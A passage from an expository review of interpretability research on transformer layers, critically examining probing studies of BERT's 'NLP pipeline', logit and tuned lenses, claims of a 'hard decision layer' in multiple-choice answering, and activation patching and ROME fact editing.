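Slobodkin and colleagues calculated that a suitable choice of lengths could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders. Even that calculation allows each task its own mix of lengths, including mixes that no ordinary text would contain. The reversal they highlight also partly supports the pipeline. With length held constant, they found parsing before entities, as the pipeline has it, and constituents likewise had a lower expected layer than semantic roles at every length.

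One could also object that distance is part of coreference. If pronouns usually stand far from the nouns they refer to, BERT does resolve them later in ordinary text, and the uncorrected order is accurate. But this may happen because information from distant words takes more layers to arrive or to combine, in which case the order is weak evidence about grammar and meaning themselves.

*Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) found an order within grammar that could have the same cause. It computed the expected layer for different parts of each sentence's structure, using 50,000 single-clause sentences. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside small phrases such as "a major stir" appeared in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependents. The paper describes this as building the structure from the bottom up. But links inside a small phrase also tend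 to span fewer words, so a model that handled near words before distant ones could show the same pattern.

Someya and colleagues also tested whether the timing affects performance. They gave BERT sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the singular "architect" could lead the model to prefer "avoids". They concluded that building the main-verb structure at the right depth is important for choosing the correct verb form. But BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 such sentences and BERT-large on 17, which is a small number of failures from which to infer an optimal timing.

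### What the averages measure

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, questioned the two measures. If both measure where BERT handles a task, both should follow the pipeline. The expected layer correlated with a task's place in the pipeline at 0.933, but the centre of gravity correlated at only 0.319, which with eight tasks is indistinguishable from no correlation. Coreference has the highest centre of gravity (15.8), but proto-roles (12.7) and relations (12.8) are lower than constituents (13.1).

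The probes for proto-roles and relations give all layers similar weights. When the weights are nearly equal, the expected layer (the average layer under those weights) falls near the middle of the network and doesn't identify where anything happens. Niu and colleagues argue that the most semantic tasks aren't localised at all, so their expected layers cannot be interpreted as locations.

The strong result for the expected layer has a similar weakness. If all 24 layers contributed equally to a task, its expected layer would be 12.5. A task that gets most of its gain from the first few layers might have an expected layer of 3. The evenly spread task then looks much later, although both begin improving at layer 1. Niu and colleagues found that the unevenness of a task's gains correlated with its place in the pipeline almost as strongly as the expected layer did (r = −0.869). Every task had its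 largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in layer 1. They suggest that the data fit equally well with parallel "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information running through all the layers, with the semantic stripe spread more evenly. Tasks would then finish in order even though none had to finish before another could start.

They also object that layer numbers are only ordinal. Layer 20 comes after layer 10, but nobody has shown that the step from 10 to 20 involves as much processing as the step from 0 to 10. If the steps are unequal, correcting for that can change which of two tasks has the later average. Suppose task A gets half its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 6, while task B gets all of it at layer 4. A's expected layer is 3.5 and B's is 4. If layer 6 does five times as much work as each of the others, and we count depth in units of work, layer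 6 sits at 10. A's average is then 5.5, which is later than B's, still at 4.

Niu and colleagues call averaging over layer numbers a statistical fallacy, which seems too strong. The number of layers is a count of processing steps, so the average is meaningful, though it doesn't measure what people usually want to know. When they replaced the average with a measure based only on the rank of each layer's gain, it still correlated with the pipeline order at −0.793 (negative because later tasks should score lower on it). The order therefore doesn't come only from treating layer numbers as distances.

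A popular summary of BERT puts surface information at the bottom, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues reanalysed the ten sentence-level tasks it is based on. The best layer for each task had a rank correlation of 0.596 with this order. The correlation fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, which test for the sentence's length and the words in it. Small changes in score could also change which layer is best, since the score for verb tense differs by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

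This is good evidence against using those ten tasks to separate grammar from meaning, but weaker evidence that BERT doesn't separate them. Three of the five "semantic" tasks test verb tense and whether the subject and object are singular or plural, which many linguists would call grammar, and Niu and colleagues agree that the labels are doubtful. The task that most clearly requires meaning, spotting a word that someone has swapped for an unsuitable one, did have its best score at the last layer.

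### GridLoc: adding position to layer

Niu and colleagues then built a probe that looks at the whole grid of positions and layers. GridLoc works in three steps:

1. In each layer, a small network assigns a weight to every token and combines their vectors into one.
2. A second set of weights combines those layer vectors into a single vector for the sentence.
3. A classifier predicts the label from that vector.

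The probe's layer weights can differ from one sentence to the next, whereas Tenney and colleagues learned one set for all sentences. The researchers trained the probe from 20 random starting points for each of the ten tasks and recorded 30 rounds of training each time.

On average across sentences, surface tasks again drew on lower layers, but the grammatical and semantic tasks were hard to tell apart, with a rank correlation of 0.134. The layer with the most weight also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation was more than one layer for six of the ten tasks, and 2.4 layers for verb tense, in a 12-layer network. A different random start changed the standard deviation for one task from 2.16 to 0.78.

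The positions were much more stable. For verb tense, the probe gave most weight to the verb in nearly every layer, and for subject number it gave most weight to the subject. So the same information was available at the same word in many layers. Researchers disagree about whether a high attention weight means that something is important, and when several layers contain the information a probe needs, training may not consistently favor one of them. Some of the instability therefore probably comes from the probe. Even so, a layer identified from a single training run of such a probe could be off by several layers.

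The only exception was the task of predicting how deeply nested a sentence is. Here the probe used different words at different depths. On average, prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.2 and nouns at layer 7.3. Both involve part-of-speech information, so a single level of the pipeline seems to spread over several layers.

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found something similar by more ordinary means. They probed a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one, and saw roughly the pipeline order in both. Then they looked more closely at parts of speech, keeping only the 1,720 words that at least one of their 26 probes had got wrong. Nouns reached their best score early. Verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in later layers, perhaps because BERT gives up some distinctions to make room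 for others or to prepare its output. Part-of-speech tagging as a whole had its best layer somewhere between 5 and 9, but that peak combines several different curves.

### Newer models

BERT is small and old by current standards. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. People cite this work as evidence that modern models also follow the pipeline, but whether it supports that claim depends on the version. The August 2025 version covers two properties, a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense, plural and so on). An October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covers eight tasks and reports the full sequence, with grammar in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. The version published in July 2026 is again about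 two properties, so it does not support the wider claim, although leaving the claim out is not the same as withdrawing it.

The results for inflection and dictionary form don't look much like a pipeline, because probes could identify both from the early layers. In English, simple linear probes identified inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer. Their accuracy for dictionary forms began at 80 to 100% and then declined, in one model from about 90% to 30%. Probes that can learn nonlinear patterns declined less, so some of the information remained in a form that was harder to read. The models seem to keep grammatical form available throughout while gradually replacing the identity of the current word with whatever helps predict the next one.

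Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, obtained their main results without trained probes. They used pairs of paraphrases, and pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For each layer of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, they measured whether close neighbours among the first sentences of the pairs had partners that were close neighbours among the second sentences. The score is 0 if the two sets are unrelated and 1 if nearest neighbours always match.

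When Acevedo and colleagues kept the word order in the representation, the score for pairs with the same grammar was above 0.7 at every layer. For paraphrases, the score was low in the first layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last layer. They say that this partially confirms the pipeline. The confirmation is only partial because grammar is still strongly represented in the middle layers, where meaning peaks.

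The way they matched the sentences also affects the results for the early layers. Two sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech already resemble each other in the model's starting vectors, before it has built any structure. Paraphrases use different words and often a different order, so they must start far apart. Towards the middle layers, the model develops a representation of the whole sentence that depends less on its wording. The meaning of a single word, such as the fact that evidence is inanimate, could be available from the first layer without raising the paraphrase score.

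*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax. Of the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was strongest, most pointed to the middle layers. These studies typically described the information as stronger in those layers, not as found only there, and the reviewers favour an account of gradual, overlapping change over a strict pipeline. They also note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places, and that 58% of all the results in the review come from BERT and its variants. A peak in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with the claim that syntax comes first, unless the earlier layers only identify words.

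### Control tasks and the limits of decoding

A probe itself learns, which creates a problem for all these studies. If it correctly labels "the" as a determiner, it may have found a feature that BERT computed, or it may have memorised the label for "the". John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to distinguish these cases. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label, so that "the" might always be category 7 and "dog" always category 2. No model could have computed these categories in advance, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

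Suppose a simple probe scores 96% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task, while a more powerful one scores 97% and 94%. Their selectivities are 26 and 3 points. The second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model, because that probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

Control tasks are particularly important when comparing layers. Li and Subramani, who included them, found that a word's identity is easiest to read in the first layers, where memorising words should also be easiest. A high score for parts of speech in an early layer therefore needs a control more than the same score in a later one. The expected layer metric partly avoids this problem because it excludes whatever the probe can get from the starting vectors and counts only what the layers add.

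Control tasks do not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Li and Subramani could decode inflection at every layer of the models they studied, but an early layer may have added it to the residual stream, where it then stayed. They found a gap between decoding and use when they tried to steer models by changing the models' vectors. In models that compress their middle layers into very few dimensions, steering was less effective in those layers, although the probes remained accurate.

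Graichen and colleagues give a broader reason for doubt. Transformers do better on formal grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb, than on phenomena that combine grammar with meaning. If probes measured what a model can use, they should succeed less often on the second kind. But 85% of the 147 probing studies the reviewers checked reported success, with no substantial differences between phenomena. Journals' preference for positive results may have hidden a difference, and the reviewers relied on each study's stated conclusions. Only 19% of the work they reviewed used interventions, so most of the literature can't show which decodable information affects the output.

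### An ordering or a sequence of steps

The average ordering of tasks has held up fairly well. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original measurements before criticising them, and de Vries and colleagues found roughly the same order in two other versions of BERT. The order also persists in a weaker form when ranks replace layer numbers. However, it is an average over many examples, and it depends partly on how far apart the relevant words are.

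A sequence of steps would require more, since the later tasks would have to use the results of the earlier ones. The closest thing to evidence for this comes from a further experiment by Acevedo and colleagues. They averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same grammar to get a "syntactic centroid" **S**, and removed from each sentence's vector **X** the part that points in the same direction:

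$$\mathbf{X} - \frac{\mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{S}}{|\mathbf{S}|^2}\,\mathbf{S}$$

They did the same for meaning, using the average over a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing the meaning component affected grammatical similarity about as much as removing the component for an unrelated sentence. Removing the grammatical component, however, reduced the similarity between paraphrases, most clearly in the middle layers. This is the asymmetry one would expect if meaning depended on grammar but not the reverse.

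A second test by Acevedo and colleagues points the other way. They checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates. At the best layer, removing the grammatical component raised the success rate from 85% to 90%, while removing the meaning component lowered it to 66%. They removed these components from vectors the model had already computed, and did not run the model further on the altered vectors. The asymmetry can therefore show how the two kinds of information overlap within a layer, but not that a later layer's semantic analysis uses an earlier layer's grammatical analysis as input.

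If BERT followed a staged model like Frazier's, its early layers would also have to work without meaning. The BERT results make a long meaning-free stage unlikely. All eight tasks had their largest gains in the first four of 24 layers, and at least two of the four tasks about roles, reference and relations had theirs in the first layer. Many of those gains probably come from easy cases, in which a pair of words is enough to suggest the label. But an interactive parser would use the same kind of cue when it reads "The evidence examined ...". Probes show that such cues are present early. To find out whether BERT uses them to work out the grammar, a researcher would have to change the cue inside the network and see whether the grammatical analysis changes.

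## Reading a decision layer from intermediate predictions

A probe looks for a property the researcher chose in advance, such as a word's part of speech. A lens converts a vector from the middle of the network into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as though the model had to produce its answer at that point. Researchers track these scores from layer to layer and often treat the point where the final answer becomes the highest-scoring token as the model's decision. *PatchLens* describes a workshop in which a participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot".

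### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. To produce its output, a transformer takes the vector after layer ℓ, adds what all the later layers contribute, rescales the result and multiplies it by a matrix *W*ᵤ, which gives every token a score (a logit). The logit lens leaves out the later contributions:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)W_U, \qquad \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

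Here *F*ₖ is what layer *k* adds, and *L* is the number of layers.

The shortcut assumes that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the output. Suppose a model represents "Paris" at layer 10 in a direction that *W*ᵤ ignores, and layer 25 copies it into the direction that raises the score of "Paris". The logit lens doesn't show "Paris" until layer 25, even if the model has been using the answer since layer 10. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the same criticism and offers a "Jacobian lens" to correct for changes in coordinates between layers.

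Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the problem was serious in several models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the current input token first in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's average final predictions by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model differed from one about 75 times its size by only 0.0068 bits.

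Their tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, made up of a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b*:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because this objective doesn't use the correct answers, it pushes the lens to imitate the later layers but not to learn facts that the model lacks.

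In the five-layer toy model from earlier, for example, the logit lens gives the score at each layer after "signed", and that score doesn't favour the comma until layer 4. A tuned lens could learn to multiply the cue (+1 for "signed", −1 for "arrived") by 3, which gives the correct final score from layer 1 onwards, before the model has used the cue. In a real network, the later layers are too complicated for one matrix to reproduce exactly, but it may still reproduce part of what they do.

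Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on features that matter to the model. They removed the directions with the most influence on the lens and found that doing so tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is good evidence that the lens isn't relying on irrelevant patterns, but it doesn't show at which layer the computation happens. The cue in the toy model would pass the same test at layer 1, because removing it there changes both the lens's prediction and the final answer.

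The choice of lens can move an apparent onset by several layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The relevant processing appears only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with the tuned lens. The paper takes this as evidence of processing in the middle layers that the logit lens doesn't detect. That may be right, but a lens that performs some of the later layers' computation would also make the onset appear earlier. Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for their study of family relations because they wanted to know how close each vector was to a readable answer, rather than what it would become after further processing.

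A tuned lens doesn't always reproduce the model's final answer, though. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Gemma 4 E4B sequences from an artificial random process, for which the correct probabilities are known. Tuned-lens predictions from intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output. The later layers had apparently moved away from a better prediction, perhaps towards patterns learned from ordinary text.

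A lens can also expose information unrelated to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked image models whether a picture contained a particular object. They could recover much about features the question had not mentioned from just the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" across the layers.

### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to argue that models commit to multiple-choice answers at a fixed layer. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-3.3-2B and Mistral-7B. They tested each model on 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). Every question had four options, and the prompt ended with "The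 correct option is: (".

At that last position, they ranked the scores of A, B, C and D after each layer, with 1 for the highest. They then averaged the rank of whichever letter the model would eventually choose. Their hard decision layer is the layer with the largest drop in that average. The printed formula has the sign the wrong way round:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell\big[\bar r_\ell - \bar r_{\ell-1}\big]$$

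When the average rank falls from 2.31 to 1.04, this formula gives −1.27, so maximising it would select the layer where the eventual answer's rank worsens most. The reported layers instead match the wording, which means maximising the previous layer's average rank minus the current layer's.

These are the results on QASC:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of the eventual letter | Questions on which it led at that layer |
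|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25 of 36 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.31 → 1.04 | 96 |
| Llama | 18 of 32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.35 → 1.42 | 62–65 |
| Granite | 32 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2.41 → 1.56 | 61–71 |
| Mistral | 20 of 32 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.86 → 1.32 | 77–83 |

The last column is calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Ranks can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which limits the combinations that could produce these figures. For Qwen, a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across 100 questions are possible only if the eventual letter ranked first on 96 questions and second on four.

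An average can jump without a jump on every question, but Qwen's results largely support the claim. On the other three datasets, the letter Qwen eventually chose led at layer 25 on 93 to 99 of the 100 questions. At layer 24 of the QASC run, it led on only about 20 to 40, close to chance.

For Llama, "hard decision" is a poor description. At layer 18, a different letter was still ahead on more than a third of QASC questions and roughly half of MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy on QASC later rose by another 15 percentage points, about half of its gain at the supposed decision. The definition allows this because some layer always has the largest drop, even if the model changes gradually or settles different questions at different depths.

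The paper also describes its accuracy figures inconsistently. In one table, they are averages over all the layers before the hard decision layer and all the layers from it onwards. In another, the same QASC figures are values from the layer just before the hard decision layer and from that layer itself. If they are averages, a gradual rise in accuracy could produce the same gap. The ranks are more informative because the paper gives them for the two layers on either side of the drop.

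Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest removing the layers after the decision to save computation. That might work for Qwen with ordinary letter labels. But if Llama's accuracy at layer 18 is 0.59, removing the later layers would lose a fifth of its correct answers on QASC.

### Choosing an option and naming its letter

Even Qwen's sharp jump doesn't show that the model chose an answer at layer 25. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to work out which option is right and then find the letter beside it. The Hard Decision Layer study tracks only the letters, at the last position. A model could identify "photosynthesis" as the answer many layers earlier, or at an earlier position, and the ranking of A to D would stay close to random until the model found the letter.

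In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tried to separate the two tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to identify the winning option from the line break after the last option and from the "Answer: (" that follows. The winner was decodable from the middle layers at the line break, but became clearly decodable only in later layers at the answer prompt.

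They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in place, so a list might begin with "C" and still have the same first answer. The probes at the line break, which were not retrained, could still predict the position of the correct option but not its letter. Near the answer the pattern reversed, and the late layers carried the letter. So the models seem to represent which option is selected before they represent its letter.

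It is less clear whether the early signal determines the answer. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that the probe reads with its counterpart from a run with a different answer. This had almost no effect at the line break after the last option but a large effect at the final "(". The signal at the line break may therefore be a by-product, or the model may have other copies of the same information.

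Another experiment by Wong and colleagues gives better evidence that early evaluation matters. At the line break after each option, a probe can read how likely the model is to choose that option. They changed only this quantity, for the correct option and the one they had swapped it with. When they transferred the values to the options with the same letters, the score of the original letter recovered by 87% in Llama and 45% in Qwen. Marking an option as correct at its own position therefore affects which letter the model produces later. Wong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the difference between the two experiments' results, because the experiments altered different amounts of the vector.

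*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division in Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers. The researchers reordered the options in a question so that the correct letter changed, then copied the vector at the last position from one run into the other. Copying it at layer 24 was enough to change the answer, but the logit lens showed the largest increases in the letter's score at layers 26 and 29. The vector therefore contained the information that the output depended on at least two layers before the lens showed these increases.

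They also kept the correct option in place and changed the labels from A–D to 1–4, and layer 29 became the important one. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 encodes the token that labels it. The attention block produced most of the effect at layer 24, and a single attention head accounted for it. We would expect this if the layer retrieves a result from elsewhere in the prompt, but the finding doesn't show where the model computed that result.

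Unusual labels make the naming step easier to see. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. It switched abruptly to the labels in the prompt at layer 29. A researcher who tracked only Q, Z, R and X would see what looks like a sudden decision at that layer, even if the model had already picked out the correct option's position.

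*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the same two steps, in which the model forms a pointer to the correct option's position and then uses it to retrieve the letter. Its interventions located the position information in middle layers, first at the correct label and then at the final token.

### Why the layer barely moves

The best argument for a real decision layer is its stability. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the largest drop came at that model's usual layer. Both exceptions were on SuperGPQA, where Llama's layer moved from 18 to 23 and Granite's from 32 to 33. The models did poorly on this dataset, so the changes were small and their location less certain. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset. The layer stayed the same in seven of eight comparisons, and in the eighth,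 Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved back to 18. Giving the models three or five options did not change the layer.

The researchers argue that a layer storing facts would vary between datasets, so this one probably helps answer multiple-choice questions. That is reasonable, but the evidence fits a layer that names the answer at least as well as one that chooses it, because the datasets differ in subject and difficulty but share the same prompt, position and letters. Fine-tuning also made small adjustments in a single pass through the data, which would not necessarily move a mechanism that already works.

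Their own test with different labels supports this reading. They relabelled the QASC options with Roman numerals and left the questions unchanged. The layer with the largest drop was still 25, but Qwen's accuracy then rose by 20 percentage points, from 0.57 after that layer to 0.77 at the end. With letters, it rose by only two points, from 0.70 to 0.72. If Qwen simply chose between the options at layer 25, changing their labels should not make the later gain so much larger.

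In the family-relations experiment by Curth and colleagues, the answers are words such as "grandson" and need no label. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the larger models that reached easy answers in that experiment several layers before hard ones, yet its instruction-tuned version kept its multiple-choice jump at layer 18 on three datasets of very different difficulty. The tasks and prompts differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if the number of layers needed to find an answer varies while the layer at which the model assigns it a letter stays the same.

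Layer 25 might also be where Qwen's vectors become readable to the logit lens. When Qwen wrote out solutions to mathematical word problems, with no options to choose from, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the most probable token still stabilised around layer 25 at all four points they checked, although the pattern was weaker. Curth and colleagues found that family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model they tested, which is close to layer 25 of 36. A change of coordinates in the middle of the network would produce a jump in any task. The effect of Roman numerals suggests that such a change doesn't fully explain Qwen's multiple-choice results.

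### Early guesses with a trained lens

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) propose that models decide more gradually, guessing in the early layers and refining the guess later. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tokens that ranked first after the first layer were among the ten most common in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer.

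They used the tuned lens, which can make frequent tokens dominate the early layers even if the model has not made a guess. If an early vector contained no information about the next token, the lens could do no better than give the model's average predictions every time, and the most common token would always come first.

Gupta and colleagues tested for a bias of this kind by training lenses that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early predictions, which makes a simple training artefact a less likely explanation. But according to their appendix, the finding applies only to the tuned lens, so it is safer to conclude that the early vectors contain little information about the next word than that the model guesses and then revises.

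This also affects their finding that models settle on easy words in earlier layers. Words like "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so nearer layer 20. A default that favours common words will be right early whenever the answer is a common word, like the toy model's early "was" after "arrived". Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the last time a word entered the top ranks, but that measure has the same problem, because a default that happens to be right may never drop out of them.

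Their account of multiple-choice questions has better support. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the option the model favoured then changed across later layers. To check the first step without a lens, they took the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it into a run on a question with options A to D. When they inserted it in early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they inserted it in later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened near the depth the lens had indicated.

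That is good evidence that the later vectors specify which kind of answer to give, but it is less informative about how the model chooses among the options. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter kept changing through the later layers, with some bias towards A. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all transformers make a single hard decision.

### Answers that change in the last layers

A model can also give a wrong answer while representing the right one. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked small and medium-sized Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answers were 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet probes at the end of the word recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words they had not seen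 in training. Probes could recover the count even when the model got it wrong.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers actively suppress the correct answer. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30%, and that layer's feed-forward block contributed much of the change. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increase was about 7%.

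The evidence for early encoding is stronger than the evidence for suppression. The lens analysis included only questions that the models got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead at the end. If the lens gives both numbers almost no probability in the early layers, the gap must grow later, whether or not the model ever came close to choosing the correct answer. The probes were also less accurate at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so in many cases the count may never have reached that position in a usable form. Datta and colleagues have some independent support from interventions. Copying in the output of one late attention head from a run on a different question weakened Qwen's preference for the correct count by 10 to 15% on their scale, when it should have strengthened that preference.

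Curth and colleagues found that on the longest family chains, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first up to 50% of the time in the middle layers, but only 10% of the time in the final layer. The top prediction in the final layer was often a blank of the kind used in fill-in exercises. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on.

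If they had ranked only the family words against one another, as the Hard Decision Layer study ranked only four letters, they could not have seen the blank outrank those words. The model may have computed the relation correctly before its predictions settled on whether to output it.

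## What happens when layers are patched, removed or reordered

Probes and lenses read a vector without affecting the model's run, so they cannot show that later layers use the information they detect. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network and compare the outputs with and without the change. They have intervened on single vectors, attention heads and whole layers, and the results have supported quite different accounts of what layers do.

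### Patching and ablation on one fact

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", the method has three steps:

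1. Run the model on the prompt and store all its vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle". The model loses track of which building the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one stored vector back at its own position and layer. Let the later layers compute as usual and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

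The total effect is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect is what the restored vector recovers:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a nearly identical prompt, where noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector brought the probability back to 0.4, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.399.

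Ablation removes a component's contribution from an otherwise intact run. A researcher might replace the output of the feed-forward block in layer 15, at the last token of "Needle", with zeros and measure how much less strongly the model predicts "Seattle". Resample ablation instead substitutes the block's output on another prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, which keeps the vector closer to those the model normally produces.

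Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while ablating it tests whether the answer needs it. The two tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B both carry information about the Space Needle:

| | Restore A alone in the noisy run | Remove A alone from the intact run |
|---|---|---|
| **Either component is enough** | "Seattle" returns | "Seattle" stays |
| **The model needs both** | "Seattle" does not return | "Seattle" disappears |

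In the top row, A is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who only ablates A will think it does nothing. A researcher who only restores A will make the same mistake in the bottom row.

Sufficiency also depends on what the researcher leaves intact. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so the words "is in downtown" still indicate that the answer is a city. Restoring a vector may therefore bring back "Seattle" by supplying only the building's identity.

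### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing changes it

When Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring late-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected.

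Meng and colleagues then restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the feed-forward blocks there at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, but those from higher layers mostly kept it. The early vectors therefore seem to work through the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks take in the subject's identity and add facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the last position.

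This favours a coarse order, in which the model identifies the subject, retrieves facts about it and then moves them to where they are used, but not a strict order within the middle layers. Meng and colleagues thought those layers accumulate information together and that any of them could store a given fact equally well.

To test this idea, they edited the model's weights. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix *W* in a feed-forward block as a lookup table, in which a "key" vector *k* for the subject retrieves a "value" vector *v*. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they chose a value that produces "Paris" and changed the matrix so that the subject's key retrieves it:

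$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \hat W k = v$$

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps limit the effect on other facts, and Λ is the correction needed to reach *v*. Edits at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15, carried over best to rephrased prompts. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success for each of 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, including some in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, while the tracing effect at that layer explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer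 raised the explained variation only to 94.8%.

Those figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. Average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explained was probably the failure at the last layer. They also tested harder edits, such as erasing a fact, and several other editing methods. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. So the mismatch is not just a result of nearly every edit succeeding.

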